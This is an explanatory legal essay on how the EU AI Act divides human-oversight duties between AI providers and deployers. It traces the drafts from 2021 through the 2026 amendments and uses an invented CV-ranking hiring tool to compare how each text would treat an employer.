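# Should EU law require organisations that use AI to oversee it themselves, or only to follow the manufacturer's instructions?

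## How EU product law divides responsibility between makers and users of AI

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It prohibits a short list of practices and sets its most detailed requirements for systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. One of those requirements is human oversight, which means that people watch an AI system in use and can disregard, correct or stop it. These people mostly work for the organisation that bought the system, not for the company that built it. Lawyers and lawmakers have disagreed since 2021 about how much responsibility for oversight the buyer should carry.

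The disagreement began with the first draft of the Act, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in April 2021. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) thought it strange that the draft did not directly require organisations to oversee the AI systems they used. On oversight, users had only to follow the manufacturer's instruction manual. A manufacturer willing to take large regulatory risks could therefore write a manual that asked for little oversight, and a user who followed it would not be liable.

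The draft legally required users to follow the manufacturer's instructions, so strict instructions would have bound them. It also required them to monitor the system while it ran, and people harmed by a system might have been able to rely on these obligations when suing for damages in a national court. The serious weakness was that the amount of oversight the law required of a bank, a police force or an employer depended on instructions written by the company selling the product.

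### Providers, deployers and the manual

The Act calls the manufacturer the "provider" and the organisation using the AI the "deployer". Article 3, in the European Commission's online edition, defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use. The 2021 draft called the deployer the "user", which misleads many readers. With a hiring tool, for example, the "user" was the employer that runs the tool, not the applicant it ranks. A hospital that builds a system for its own wards and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer, so it writes its own instructions for use.

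The main requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. Smuha (2025), in an introduction to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes two kinds. Some are part of a product that already falls under EU safety law, such as a toy or a medical device. Annex I of the Act lists these product laws. Others stand alone and mainly endanger fundamental rights, such as software for hiring people, detecting exam fraud or predicting crimes. These uses are listed in Annex III.

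Every high-risk system must come with instructions for use. Under Article 13, these must describe the system's purpose, the level of accuracy the deployer can expect, the circumstances that may lower it, the foreseeable risks and the human oversight measures. Because the provider writes the instructions, it has considerable influence over the deployer's legal position. The Act's definitions add to that influence, because a system's "intended purpose" is whatever use the provider has specified in the instructions, the sales material and the technical documentation.

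Article 14 provides for two types of oversight measure. The provider builds some into the system before sale, such as a stop button, where technically feasible. The deployer carries out the others, such as having a second employee confirm a result, but the provider also identifies these before sale. The provider must also supply the system in a form that enables the people the deployer assigns to oversee it to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely.

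The same article requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on a machine's output. For example, a recruiter who sees a ranking before opening the files may find reasons to agree with it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address two causes of the bias: the system's design and the context in which people use it. The deployer largely controls that context. Even if the provider puts a warning on the screen, the deployer decides how many files the overseer has to clear in a day.

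A law can require deployers to oversee AI systems in two ways. It can require them to follow the provider's instructions, in which case the provider determines how much oversight they must carry out. Or it can require oversight directly, regardless of the provider's instructions. The 2021 draft of the AI Act included only the first kind of oversight duty for deployers.

### An invented example: the CV-ranking tool

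Suppose an employer receives several hundred applications for each job it advertises and buys a tool that ranks CVs. The manual's only instruction on oversight is that a recruiter should review results "as needed". This invented example will be used throughout.

Such products exist, and Annex III of the Act lists systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates as high-risk. One of the European Commission's examples is a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions or past hiring data and produces scores or a "top 5" list. The Commission classifies the tool as high-risk even though recruiters can review and override the ranking, because the scores are a primary input to the decision and could push candidates of a certain gender or with disabilities down the list. By contrast, a tool that only organises CV information into a searchable database falls under an exception for narrow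 procedural tasks.

The words "as needed" do not specify whether a recruiter should read only the top of the list or also a sample from the bottom, where a good candidate whom the tool had wrongly marked down would be. They also do not specify how long a review should take, or what should happen when the recruiter keeps disagreeing with the tool. Suppose the employer gives one recruiter an afternoon for 400 applications, and the recruiter opens only the ten that the tool ranked highest. Under the 2021 draft, the employer could have answered any complaint about oversight by pointing to the manual, because the recruiter had reviewed the results and nobody had thought more was needed.

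### How a product reaches the market

The Commission took this division of labour from a method that the EU has used since 1985 for products such as lifts, toys and protective equipment, and that lawyers now call the New Legislative Framework. A 2008 decision supplies the general template, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius traced much of the draft AI Act's wording to it. Smuha calls the final Act product safety legislation "at heart". The method has a fixed order of steps, and the CV-ranking tool would go through them as follows.

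EU product law starts with essential requirements, which lawmakers write in general terms. For high-risk AI, they cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. European standards organisations, which are private bodies, then write technical standards that set out what the requirements mean in practice. The EU's toy safety rules, for instance, have a separate standard for trampolines. A provider that follows the relevant standard gets a legal presumption that its product complies. Providers may instead interpret the requirements themselves, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought this was harder and riskier, and expected most of the real rule-making to take place in the standards.

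The next step is the conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets the requirements before it is sold. For some products, an independent certification firm, which EU law calls a notified body, must take part, but no outside body assesses the CV-ranking tool. Article 43 requires providers in seven of the eight areas of Annex III, including employment, to assess their own systems through "internal control". Under Annex VI, the provider verifies that its quality management system follows the Act, examines its own technical documentation against the essential requirements, and checks its design and development process. By contrast, a public authority, such as the European Medicines Agency, assesses medicines itself before allowing them onto the market.

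If the provider is satisfied, it must draw up a declaration of conformity under Article 16, register the system where the Act requires it, and affix the CE marking, which is also found on toys and chargers. Products with the marking can move freely through the European Economic Area, which EU Monitor, in its summary of the 2008 decision, *Besluit 2008/768*, lists as the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The provider can now sell the ranking tool to employers in any of these countries. National market surveillance authorities may investigate later, and the provider must keep collecting information on how the system performs.

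The employer becomes involved only at the last step, when it uses the tool. By then the provider has designed the tool, chosen the oversight measures, written the manual and judged all of it adequate.

### Why the duties gather on the manufacturer's side

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found that the vast majority of the draft's obligations fell on the provider. This is partly because the 2008 decision is based on the presumption that the manufacturer knows the design best, and partly because the main check takes place before the sale, when the provider may not yet have a single customer. At that stage, the provider can document its training data and measure its error rates, but it cannot document how much time a future employer will give a recruiter to read CVs. The assessment can therefore cover oversight as a feature of the design and as a passage in the manual, but not how recruiters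 actually read CVs once the system is in use.

The product-safety model also suits the single market. Smuha names the fear of diverging national rules as one of the two motives for the Act. Its common requirements prevent member states from imposing their own restrictions on AI unless the Act allows it. A requirement attached to the product applies in every member state, so one assessment is enough for all of them. How each office should staff its oversight is a different kind of question, which the model has no natural place for.

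The model does include one safeguard against lax manuals. Article 14 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and Article 13 requires complete and clear instructions. A manual that calls only for oversight "as needed" arguably fails both requirements, and an authority could take action against the provider. But the company that wrote the ranking tool's manual is the first to assess it, and an authority would review it only later, if at all. Under the 2021 draft, proving that the provider had broken the law would also not have shown that the employer had.

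Lawmakers can also dictate what the manual must contain, as they did in one area, remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition in a crowd. The provider's measures must ensure that the deployer takes no action on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Union or national law may lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. Article 14 sets no comparable minimum for AI used in hiring.

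### Where the law stands

The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 partly addresses the 2021 criticism. Article 26 directly requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but the provider still indicates the measures those people carry out.

This duty does not apply yet, so there is no enforcement record to judge it by. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the date for the uses in Annex III, which include hiring, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys, the date is now 2 August 2028.

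According to the regulation's text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act's high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. If the provider of the CV-ranking tool put it on the market in autumn 2027 and never redesigned it, a private employer using it might never owe the Article 26 duty for that tool.

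There are three views on what duties deployers should have. Some want a fuller direct duty, because the deployer alone decides who oversees the system, how much time they have and how free they are to disagree with it. Others would leave the duty mainly with providers, who know how the system works and can build safeguards into it once for all their customers. A third group holds that lawmakers trust human oversight too much, and that an overseer who misses the machine's errors protects nobody, whichever party had to supply one.

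## What the law has asked of deployers, from the 2021 draft to the 2026 amendments

The earliest known draft of the AI Act protected overseers better than the version the Commission later published. It was dated January 2021 and leaked to the press in mid-April, a week before the official proposal. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius compared the two and found that the leaked draft would have required providers to specify organisational measures for oversight and users to follow them. These measures were meant partly to let an overseer reject the system or its output "without any reason to fear negative consequences".

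The two authors noted a similarity to guidelines that EU data protection authorities issued in 2018, which say that people who review automated decisions need authority and competence. This authority comes from the employer, not from the software. A recruiter who has to justify to a manager every disagreement with the CV-ranking tool, but never has to justify agreeing with it, will rarely use an "override" button.

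Even so, the leaked draft made this protection depend on the manual. The provider had to write the measures down, and the user had to carry them out. A provider that left them out would have broken the law, but its users would have had no measures to carry out.

### The April 2021 proposal

The published proposal dropped the organisational measures. Article 29 instead emphasised the user's "discretion in organising its own resources and activities" when carrying out the oversight measures that the provider had indicated. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called this a volte-face. The need for competence, training and authority appeared only in a recital, one of the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties of their own.

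The rest of Article 29, which the European Parliament (2023) later printed beside its own amendments, was short. Besides following the instructions and using them to monitor the system, users had to keep the logs it generated and, where they controlled the input data, make sure it was relevant.

One duty could override the manual. If a user had reason to think that following the instructions might endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it had to tell the provider or distributor and suspend the system. An employer that noticed the CV-ranking tool marking women down could not have kept using it just because the manual allowed it. But the employer had to notice the problem first, and a recruiter who opens only the ten highest-ranked files would find that hard. The duty was therefore less likely to be triggered when the manual required less oversight.

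### The Council's version: the law decides who, the manual decides what

In the EU's ordinary procedure, the Commission proposes a law. The Council, which represents national governments, and the directly elected Parliament each settle their own version, then negotiate a common text.

In December 2022, EU ministers adopted a "general approach" (Council of the EU, 2022) that turned the recital's wording into a duty. Users had to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". This was the first official text to give users an oversight duty that did not depend on the manufacturer's instructions.

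The same article also tied the work of oversight to the provider's instructions. Its fourth paragraph required users to "implement human oversight" and to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions of use", a phrase that most naturally applies to both duties. An employer would therefore have had to pick a suitable recruiter, who would then have followed the provider's instructions. If those called for review "as needed", the recruiter might have had very little to do.

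The governments do not seem to have regarded the new duty as a large step. In November 2022 their ambassadors agreed unanimously to send the text to ministers unchanged, and the covering note lists the main changes over several pages without mentioning the duty.

### Parliament's version: oversight under the law's own requirements

Parliament went further in June 2023. It renamed users "deployers", and its amendment 401 gave them three duties "to the extent deployers exercise control" over the system. They had to implement human oversight in line with the Regulation. They had to ensure that overseers were competent, properly qualified and trained, and had the resources for "effective supervision". They also had to check regularly that the system's robustness and cybersecurity measures still worked.

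The reference to the Regulation rather than to the instructions was important because it would have let an authority hold an employer to a standard even where the instructions required almost nothing. The word "effective" also mattered, because a provider could not have weakened the requirement by redefining it.

One weakness of the amendment was that it did not define control. An employer that rents the CV-ranking tool as an online service cannot change the model or see how it ranks CVs, so it might have argued that it controlled very little of the system. The better reply is that an employer always controls its own recruiters, but the amendment referred to control over the system, not the staff.

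The other weakness was circularity, because the Regulation's requirements for oversight are in Article 14, which is addressed to providers and relies on measures that they build in or identify. Parliament also kept the paragraph on the deployer's discretion in implementing "the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", and extended it to the new duties. A deployer could therefore still have argued that the manual defined its task, although Amendment 401 weakened that argument considerably.

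Other amendments added further duties. Employers had to consult workers' representatives, and seek an agreement with them, before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers had to tell people when a system helped to make decisions about them, and inform them of their right to an explanation. They had to report risks to the national authority as well as to the provider. Amendment 413 would have required almost every deployer of a system listed in Annex III to carry out an impact assessment before first using it.

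### What the final Act took from each

Article 26 of the final Act (in the European Commission's online edition) is closer to the Council's version. Its requirement that overseers have competence, training and authority comes from the Council's sentence. It also requires "the necessary support", which is not in the Council's sentence and is weaker, or at least vaguer, than the "necessary resources" that Parliament wanted.

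The Council would have tied deployers' implementation of oversight to the manufacturer's instructions, and Parliament would have tied it to the Regulation's own requirements. The negotiators left out both clauses. The final Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight but does not explicitly require them to carry it out. This omission is the main reason lawyers can read the duty in different ways.

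The oversight duty also no longer includes the condition about control, which remains only in the paragraphs on input data and logs. A deployer therefore cannot avoid the duty to assign suitable people by arguing that it does not control the system.

The final Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the workers affected, but not to seek an agreement. Deployers must report risks to the authority, as Parliament wanted. All three earlier texts required them to stop using a system after a serious incident, but the final Act requires them to report the incident immediately and mentions suspension only where following the instructions may create a risk. Banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law.

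### How Articles 13, 14 and 26 fit together

Suppose the provider of the CV-ranking tool is more careful than the one in the original example and decides that recruiters should read twenty randomly chosen low-ranked CVs for every vacancy. Software cannot do that reading, so under Article 14 the check is a measure for the deployer to carry out. Article 13 requires the provider to describe it in the instructions for use.

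Article 26(1) then requires the employer to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that it uses the tool as instructed. This wording came from Parliament and is more demanding than the 2021 proposal. Handing the manual to the recruiters would not be enough. The employer would need some way to ensure that the reading is done, such as a step in the hiring process that nobody can skip.

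Article 26(2) governs who reads the twenty CVs. Article 26(3) leaves the employer free to organise its own resources, so it may decide which recruiter reads them and on which day. Under Article 26(5), the employer must monitor the tool on the basis of the instructions, and must suspend its use if following the instructions may create a risk. An employer that didn't read the twenty CVs would break the law even though no article of the Act mentions sampling, because the provider's measure has become part of the employer's legal duty.

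If the manual requires only review "as needed", the same chain of articles requires almost nothing of the employer. Article 26(1) obliges the employer to follow an instruction with hardly any content, and Article 26(5) obliges it to monitor on the same basis. Only Article 26(2) does not refer to the provider or the manual.

The two-person check for remote biometric identification also reaches deployers through the provider's instructions. The 2021 proposal required providers to design for the check, to let the system record who the two people were, and to put the check in the manual. The Council added that the two must work separately, and it introduced the exception for policing, borders and asylum. The final Act kept both changes. It addresses the rule to the provider, as a requirement for its oversight measures. A deployer that skips the second person breaches its duty to follow the instructions,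 but the Act gives it no separate duty to carry out the check.

The police, by contrast, have one duty that applies regardless of the manufacturer's instructions. Under Article 26(10), they may not take a decision that harms a person's legal position based solely on a match from "post-remote" identification, which means searching recorded footage for a face after the event. This ban applies even where national law lifts the two-person check. A court or comparable authority must also approve the search for a suspect no later than 48 hours after it begins, unless the police are making a first identification based on objective facts linked to the offence. Lawmakers could evidently impose an oversight duty directly on the organisation using the system when they wanted to.

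### Does Article 26(2) settle only who oversees?

No court has interpreted Article 26(2), because the duty does not apply yet. Read narrowly, it only requires the deployer to choose suitable people, and the provider decides what they do. A broader reading would also require the deployer to provide enough oversight to deal with the system's risks, even if the provider's instructions lack detail.

The verb "assign" supports the narrow reading, because a deployer can assign a task without defining it. The surrounding paragraphs also tie the content of oversight to the provider. Article 26(3) refers to the measures "indicated by the provider", and Article 26(5) requires monitoring on the basis of the instructions. Parliament proposed a duty to implement oversight under the Regulation's own requirements, but the final text does not include it. A deployer facing a fine would also argue that EU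 law requires a clear legal basis for a penalty, and that the word "assign" does not specify how many CVs to review or how many minutes to spend on them.

The drafting history supports this reading less than it first appears to. The negotiators also left out a sentence from the Council that tied the implementation of oversight to the instructions. If they had wanted the instructions to determine everything about oversight, keeping that sentence would have been the simplest way to say so.

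The wording of Article 26(2) also creates a problem for the narrow reading. Competence, training, authority and support must be "necessary", which implies a purpose. Article 14 provides one, which is to prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that arise when people use the system. If the manual were the only measure, a meaningless instruction would make no support "necessary", and a provider could leave the deployer with no real duty by writing a worse manual.

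The recital behind the article weakly supports the same reading, though a recital cannot create a duty that the article lacks. *Recital 91*, as given in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online guide to the Act, treats human oversight "as set out in this Regulation" as separate from the instructions for use, and as something that the assigned people must carry out. It also gives the need to monitor how systems perform "in a real-life setting" as one reason for placing duties on deployers. A provider cannot do all of that monitoring from outside.

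The limit on providers' risk management is a further reason to doubt that lawmakers left the amount of oversight entirely to providers. The Council's text confined this duty to risks that the provider could reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information, and Article 9 of the final Act keeps that limit. A provider can warn employers that a hurried recruiter will miss errors, but it cannot give the recruiter more time. If Article 26(2) does not cover the recruiter's workload either, nothing in the Act clearly does.

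The most convincing reading lies between the two. Article 26(2) does not let an authority invent oversight measures, so an employer whose manual says little about oversight does not have to check a sample of the lowest-ranked applications or appoint a second reader. But the employer must enable its recruiter to oversee the tool. Someone with one afternoon for 400 applications cannot judge when a review is "needed", however well trained, and "necessary support" can reasonably include time. Article 26(3) gives the employer discretion over staffing, but that discretion exists to implement oversight, so the employer can hardly rely on it to make oversight impossible.

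On this reading, the paragraph affects the amount of oversight only in extreme cases. The single afternoon would probably be too little to comply, but an employer could not tell from the paragraph whether two days are enough.

### The CV-ranking tool under three texts

The table applies three versions of the law to a private employer whose manual calls for review "as needed".

| Question | Commission proposal, 2021 | Parliament's text, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
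|---|---|---|---|
| Who may review the rankings? | Anyone the employer chooses | A competent, qualified and trained person with the necessary resources | A person with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| What must the reviewer do? | Whatever the manual requires | Whatever the Regulation's oversight requirements demand, so far as the employer controls the system | What the manual requires; any further duty is open to dispute |
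| Does one afternoon for 400 applications break the law? | No, if the employer followed the manual | Probably, because supervision could not be effective | Arguably, for lack of "necessary support" |
| What if the employer finds that the tool marks women down? | Tell the provider or distributor and suspend the tool | Do the same and also tell the authority | Do the same and also tell the authority |
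| Must the employer tell applicants about the tool? | No | Yes, including its purpose and their right to an explanation | Yes |
| Must it assess the impact on rights before first use? | No | Yes | No, unless it provides public services |

The third row contains the largest change since 2021. Against a complaint about the single afternoon, the employer would have had a complete defence under the proposal and a poor one under Parliament's text. Under the Act it has an arguable defence, but would be unwise to rely on it. The Council's 2022 text would have been slightly safer for the employer than the Act because it did not mention support.

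### The impact assessment

Parliament's amendment 413 was the most ambitious attempt to make deployers think about oversight for themselves. Before first using a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure, a deployer would have had to assess the system's impact in the specific context of use. The assessment would have had to cover the groups likely to be affected, the risks to marginalised people, a detailed plan for reducing the harms, and the deployer's governance, including human oversight, complaint-handling and redress.

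A deployer that could not identify a detailed plan for reducing the risks would not have been allowed to use the system. Deployers other than small and medium-sized companies would also have had to notify the authority and bodies such as equality organisations and trade unions, and give them six weeks to respond.

Article 27 of the final Act is much narrower. It applies to public bodies, to private organisations that provide public services, and to deployers that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. A city council that buys the CV-ranking tool must make the assessment, but a supermarket chain that buys the same tool need not, although applicants face the same ranking. The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority, but Article 27 does not expressly bar it from using the system if its plan is inadequate.

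Parliament also wanted deployers to describe the governance they would put in place themselves, but Article 27 requires them to describe how they will implement the oversight measures "according to the instructions for use". Even the one document in which a deployer must reason about its own circumstances therefore bases oversight on the manual. If the manual calls for review "as needed", the city council could complete that part of the assessment in one sentence.

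### Fines

A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or, if it is a business, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures. The 2021 proposal had higher limits of €20 million and 4%. Each member state decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies, so a police force or a city council may face no fine in some countries.

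A deployer faces the same maximum fine for ignoring the manufacturer's instructions as for assigning oversight to somebody unsuitable. A provider that breaches its main obligations also faces that maximum, so lawmakers took the deployer's duties seriously, at least on paper.

The €15 million ceiling on fines does not cover Article 27, which requires the impact assessment. Member states must set their own penalties for a deployer that never makes one, and these may differ. Under the regulation that amended the Act in 2026, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a breach of any applicable provision can lead to a fine under that ceiling, but only in cases that the Commission's AI Office handles. The AI Office deals with a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. An ordinary employer or hospital that buys a tool from an unrelated provider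 remains under national supervision.

### What changed in 2026

The 2026 regulation did not change the wording of Article 26, so the duties in that article are still those of 2024. The Commission must now cover them in its forthcoming guidelines.

The regulation did change which systems Article 26 covers. It moved machinery to a part of Annex I where only a few of the Act's provisions apply, and Article 26 is not one of them. The Commission must instead write AI requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. These must reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, all of which are matters for the manufacturer. For example, if a factory robot relies on high-risk AI to detect workers in its path, its maker will have to design for human oversight, but the factory will have no duty under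 Article 26 to assign a competent overseer.

For other regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, the amendments instead let the Commission limit the provider's obligations, including those on human oversight, where product law already protects people at least as well. The Commission may not limit provisions beyond Article 25. A hospital's duty under Article 26 to assign competent people to oversee a diagnostic system will therefore remain, even if sector law replaces the provider's obligations.

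The regulation also softened a more general duty concerning staff. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones, to ensure "to their best extent" that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. AI literacy is the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. Providers and deployers must now only take measures "to support the development" of that literacy, and need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The regulation's stated reason is that a stringent duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

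Companies nearly lost the duty. The Commission had proposed replacing it with a task for governments, and the member states' negotiators kept that idea. Under a compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in March, the member states and the Commission would have encouraged companies to train their staff, through training opportunities, information and other non-binding measures. According to the text, this encouragement would complement binding duties on training and competence elsewhere in the Act, such as Article 26(2).

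The final regulation kept a legal duty on companies but left out that reference to Article 26(2). The omission should make no difference, because the statement that nobody has to guarantee a level of literacy applies only to Article 4. Article 26(2) still requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence, which under Recital 91 includes an adequate level of AI literacy. An employer may therefore have some staff who know little about AI, but it may not assign one of them to oversee the CV-ranking tool.

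Article 4, the softened AI literacy duty, already applies, but Article 26(2) will not apply to hiring tools until December 2027. Until then, Article 4 is the only rule in the Act on the competence of a recruiter who reviews a hiring tool's rankings.

Two smaller changes affect what deployers do for themselves. Deployers that must carry out an impact assessment may now refer to, or copy from, the data protection impact assessment they have already made, and the AI Office's template should make this easier. This saves work, but it also makes it easier to submit an assessment with little new thought about oversight.

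The other change allows deployers to use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to look for discrimination. The 2021 proposal allowed only the providers of high-risk systems to do this. The conditions are strict: the check must not be possible with other data, and the deployer must not share the data outside the organisation and must delete it once it has corrected the bias. An employer could, for example, check whether the CV-ranking tool marks down applicants with disabilities, which the manual might not cover. The regulation states expressly that the new power does not oblige anyone to check for bias.

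## The case for a direct duty on deployers

Critics of the 2021 draft agreed that it demanded too little of organisations using high-risk AI but disagreed about what to add. Legal scholars focused on oversight. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that users had no oversight duty of their own. Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, pointed to the consequences of "vesting too much trust in providers". The European Parliament then proposed that deployers oversee AI under the law's own requirements. According to Pingen (2023), in *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*, Parliament's amendments took account of proposals from the Conference on the Future of Europe, a series of citizens' debates that ended in 2022. One of those proposals was to ensure human oversight of AI.

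Two data protection bodies also took a position in *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021): the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions. They welcomed the draft's article on human oversight but wanted that oversight to be "highly qualified". They also wanted the law to state clearly which responsibilities fell on the user, provider, importer and distributor.

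Campaigners mainly wanted users to consider harm before switching a system on. A statement by 114 civil society organisations, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), called on users to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights, verify that it complied with the Act and register each use in a public database. None of these is a duty to oversee the system while it runs. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network that helped to draft the statement, later proposed a detailed article on impact assessments but left users' existing duties under Article 29 unchanged. Much of what campaigners wrote therefore supports an oversight duty only indirectly.

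### Providers gain when oversight looks cheap

The provider writes the manual, but the customer pays for the work it requires. Suppose a vacancy attracts 400 applications and reading each CV properly takes three minutes. If the manual required the recruiter to read them all, each vacancy would take 20 hours of reading, and few employers would buy a ranking tool on those terms. An instruction to review applications "as needed" adds no cost that a buyer can calculate. Even a conscientious provider may therefore lose sales to a competitor whose manual requires less work.

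Most providers of Annex III systems also assess their own products, so no independent body has to approve the instructions before the system is sold. EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* (2022) objected that the draft left private companies to detect and reduce risks to fundamental rights, whether or not they had the expertise, resources and "vested interest" to do so. EDRi also feared that this approach would let large technology firms set the terms on which public services operate.

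The EDPB and EDPS proposed replacing self-assessment of high-risk systems, as a general rule, with assessment by an outside body before sale. An independent assessor could reject a lax manual without any new duty on deployers, so the conflict of interest does not by itself prove that such a duty is needed.

The best reply is that deployers have a similar conflict of interest. An employer buys the CV-ranking tool to save recruiters' time, but it also pays whoever checks the results. The provider pays nothing for the checking and may even prefer a strict manual, because it could then blame customers who fail to follow it. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a related incentive in *Automation bias in the AI Act*. To show that they have dealt with automation bias, providers might design systems that encourage overseers to reject the output too often. The resulting mistakes would harm the deployer and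 the people affected.

The conflict of interest is a good reason not to let the provider alone decide how much oversight is enough, but it doesn't suggest that an employer would choose better. A direct duty solves the problem only if it includes a standard that neither company can lower, which was the purpose of the words "effective supervision" in Parliament's amendment.

### The harm depends on where people use the system

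Whether a system causes harm can depend on where it is used. EDRi gave the example of a facial authentication system that meets every technical requirement in the Act. Installed in a particular shopping centre, it may still subject visitors to disproportionate surveillance and discourage them from exercising their rights. The provider's assessment, made before the sale, would not reveal this.

The EDPB and EDPS also argued that a provider cannot always assess every use of its system, so its risk assessment will be more general than a user's. They therefore wanted users who are responsible for personal data to make a second, more detailed assessment that considers the specific context.

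*Regulating AI in Europe* (Edwards, 2022), a legal opinion commissioned by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent UK research body, applied this reasoning directly to oversight. Product safety law assumes that the manufacturer knows best how to make a product safe. Edwards accepted this for dishwashers and toys but argued that AI is different, because its behaviour can change with new data and new uses, and because the way customers adapt it may matter as much as how the provider built it. Edwards also argued that only deployers can effectively put human oversight in place. Edwards cited UK disputes over Uber's use of facial recognition to verify identity as evidence that such a system can discriminate against workers of colour when a company applies it to its own workforce.

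The provider of a hiring tool cannot determine in advance, in its instructions, whether a particular result will be fair. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider that considers its tool fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose ten women and ten men apply, and the tool selects three women and four men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool fails the provider's test, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. Someone has to judge whether this result is unfair or a product of small numbers, which requires knowledge of the vacancy and the applicants that the provider does not have. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the overseer would not have to adopt the provider's threshold and should apply EU discrimination law instead.

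Even Haataja and Bryson (2023), who opposed heavier duties on deployers, agreed in *The European Parliament's AI Regulation* that the specific deployment determines which harms are possible and likely. They objected that requiring every deployer to assess its system, consult stakeholders and notify an authority would impose serious obligations on many more organisations, and they expected compliance to fall. They also feared that companies would avoid the rules by pretending that their software was not "intelligent".

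These objections were aimed at Parliament's impact assessment and consultation duties. Haataja and Bryson listed human oversight among the things deployers were already expected to do under earlier drafts, and did not criticise it. The cost argument is therefore much weaker against a duty to oversee the system than against a duty to produce a lengthy assessment of it.

Another possible reply is that providers can learn about context from their customers. Article 14 already requires oversight measures to suit the context of use, and Article 72 requires providers to collect information on how their systems perform after sale. But as Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out in *Better together?*, the Act does not require providers and deployers to cooperate in designing oversight. They argue that the two should do so before the deployer first uses the system. Otherwise an employer may reject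 hundreds of people before the provider of the CV-ranking tool learns that its oversight measures do not work.

The argument from context is persuasive about who should decide how to organise oversight, but it does not show that deployers understand the system well enough to catch its errors. The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledged this in *Three proposals to strengthen the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, saying that deployers can see a system's actual effects but may lack the legal or practical means to correct it.

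### Software cannot give an overseer time or authority

Corrêa and colleagues list three common reasons why human supervision becomes a formality: overseers have too little time to assess the output, lack training, or have no formal authority to overrule the system. When an employer uses AI in hiring, the provider can write training material and add an override button, but only the employer can give recruiters more time or permission to use the button.

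Research on automation bias also supports a direct duty on deployers. Laux and Ruschemeier list workload, tiredness, task complexity and the social environment among its likely causes. A deployer can reduce the workload, test candidates' susceptibility to bias before appointing them as overseers, and make teams more diverse. It might not take these measures voluntarily, partly because they can be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will treat their own duty as a matter of notification and only tell overseers that automation bias exists.

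Protection from reprisals is the clearest example of something only the deployer can provide. A recruiter who recommends the applicant ranked 200th will have to explain the choice if the new employee performs badly, whereas nobody is likely to question the choice of a top-ranked applicant who does badly. The leaked draft of January 2021 included a rule meant to address this pressure, but the final Act has no equivalent. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but this does not cover a recruiter who merely disagrees with a ranking.

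A manual-based duty can affect staffing, because a manual can include organisational measures, as the leaked draft required. For example, a manual could set a minimum time for reviewing each application, and Article 26(1) would require the employer to comply. The better argument for a direct duty is that lawmakers who already know they want overseers to be free from reprisals can require this of every deployer in a single rule. If they rely on manuals instead, some providers will leave the protection out, and the overseers using those systems will not have it.

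A second reply is that the problem isn't specific to AI. Haataja and Bryson argued that hiring changes people's lives whether or not an employer uses software, and that the Act should not impose burdens that are not directly relevant to AI. Overworked recruiters do make unfair decisions with paper files too. But a recruiter who has one afternoon for 400 paper applications will know that most of them remain unread. An AI tool ranks all of them, so every application appears to have received attention. That is a reason to regulate the recruiter's workload specifically when an employer uses such a tool.

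The data protection authorities have continued to make this point since the Act's adoption. In a paper on human oversight of automated decision-making, the EDPS (2025) criticised overly optimistic assumptions about how people monitor such systems. It argued that oversight "must be carefully structured" to be meaningful, and aimed to explore practical measures for both providers and deployers.

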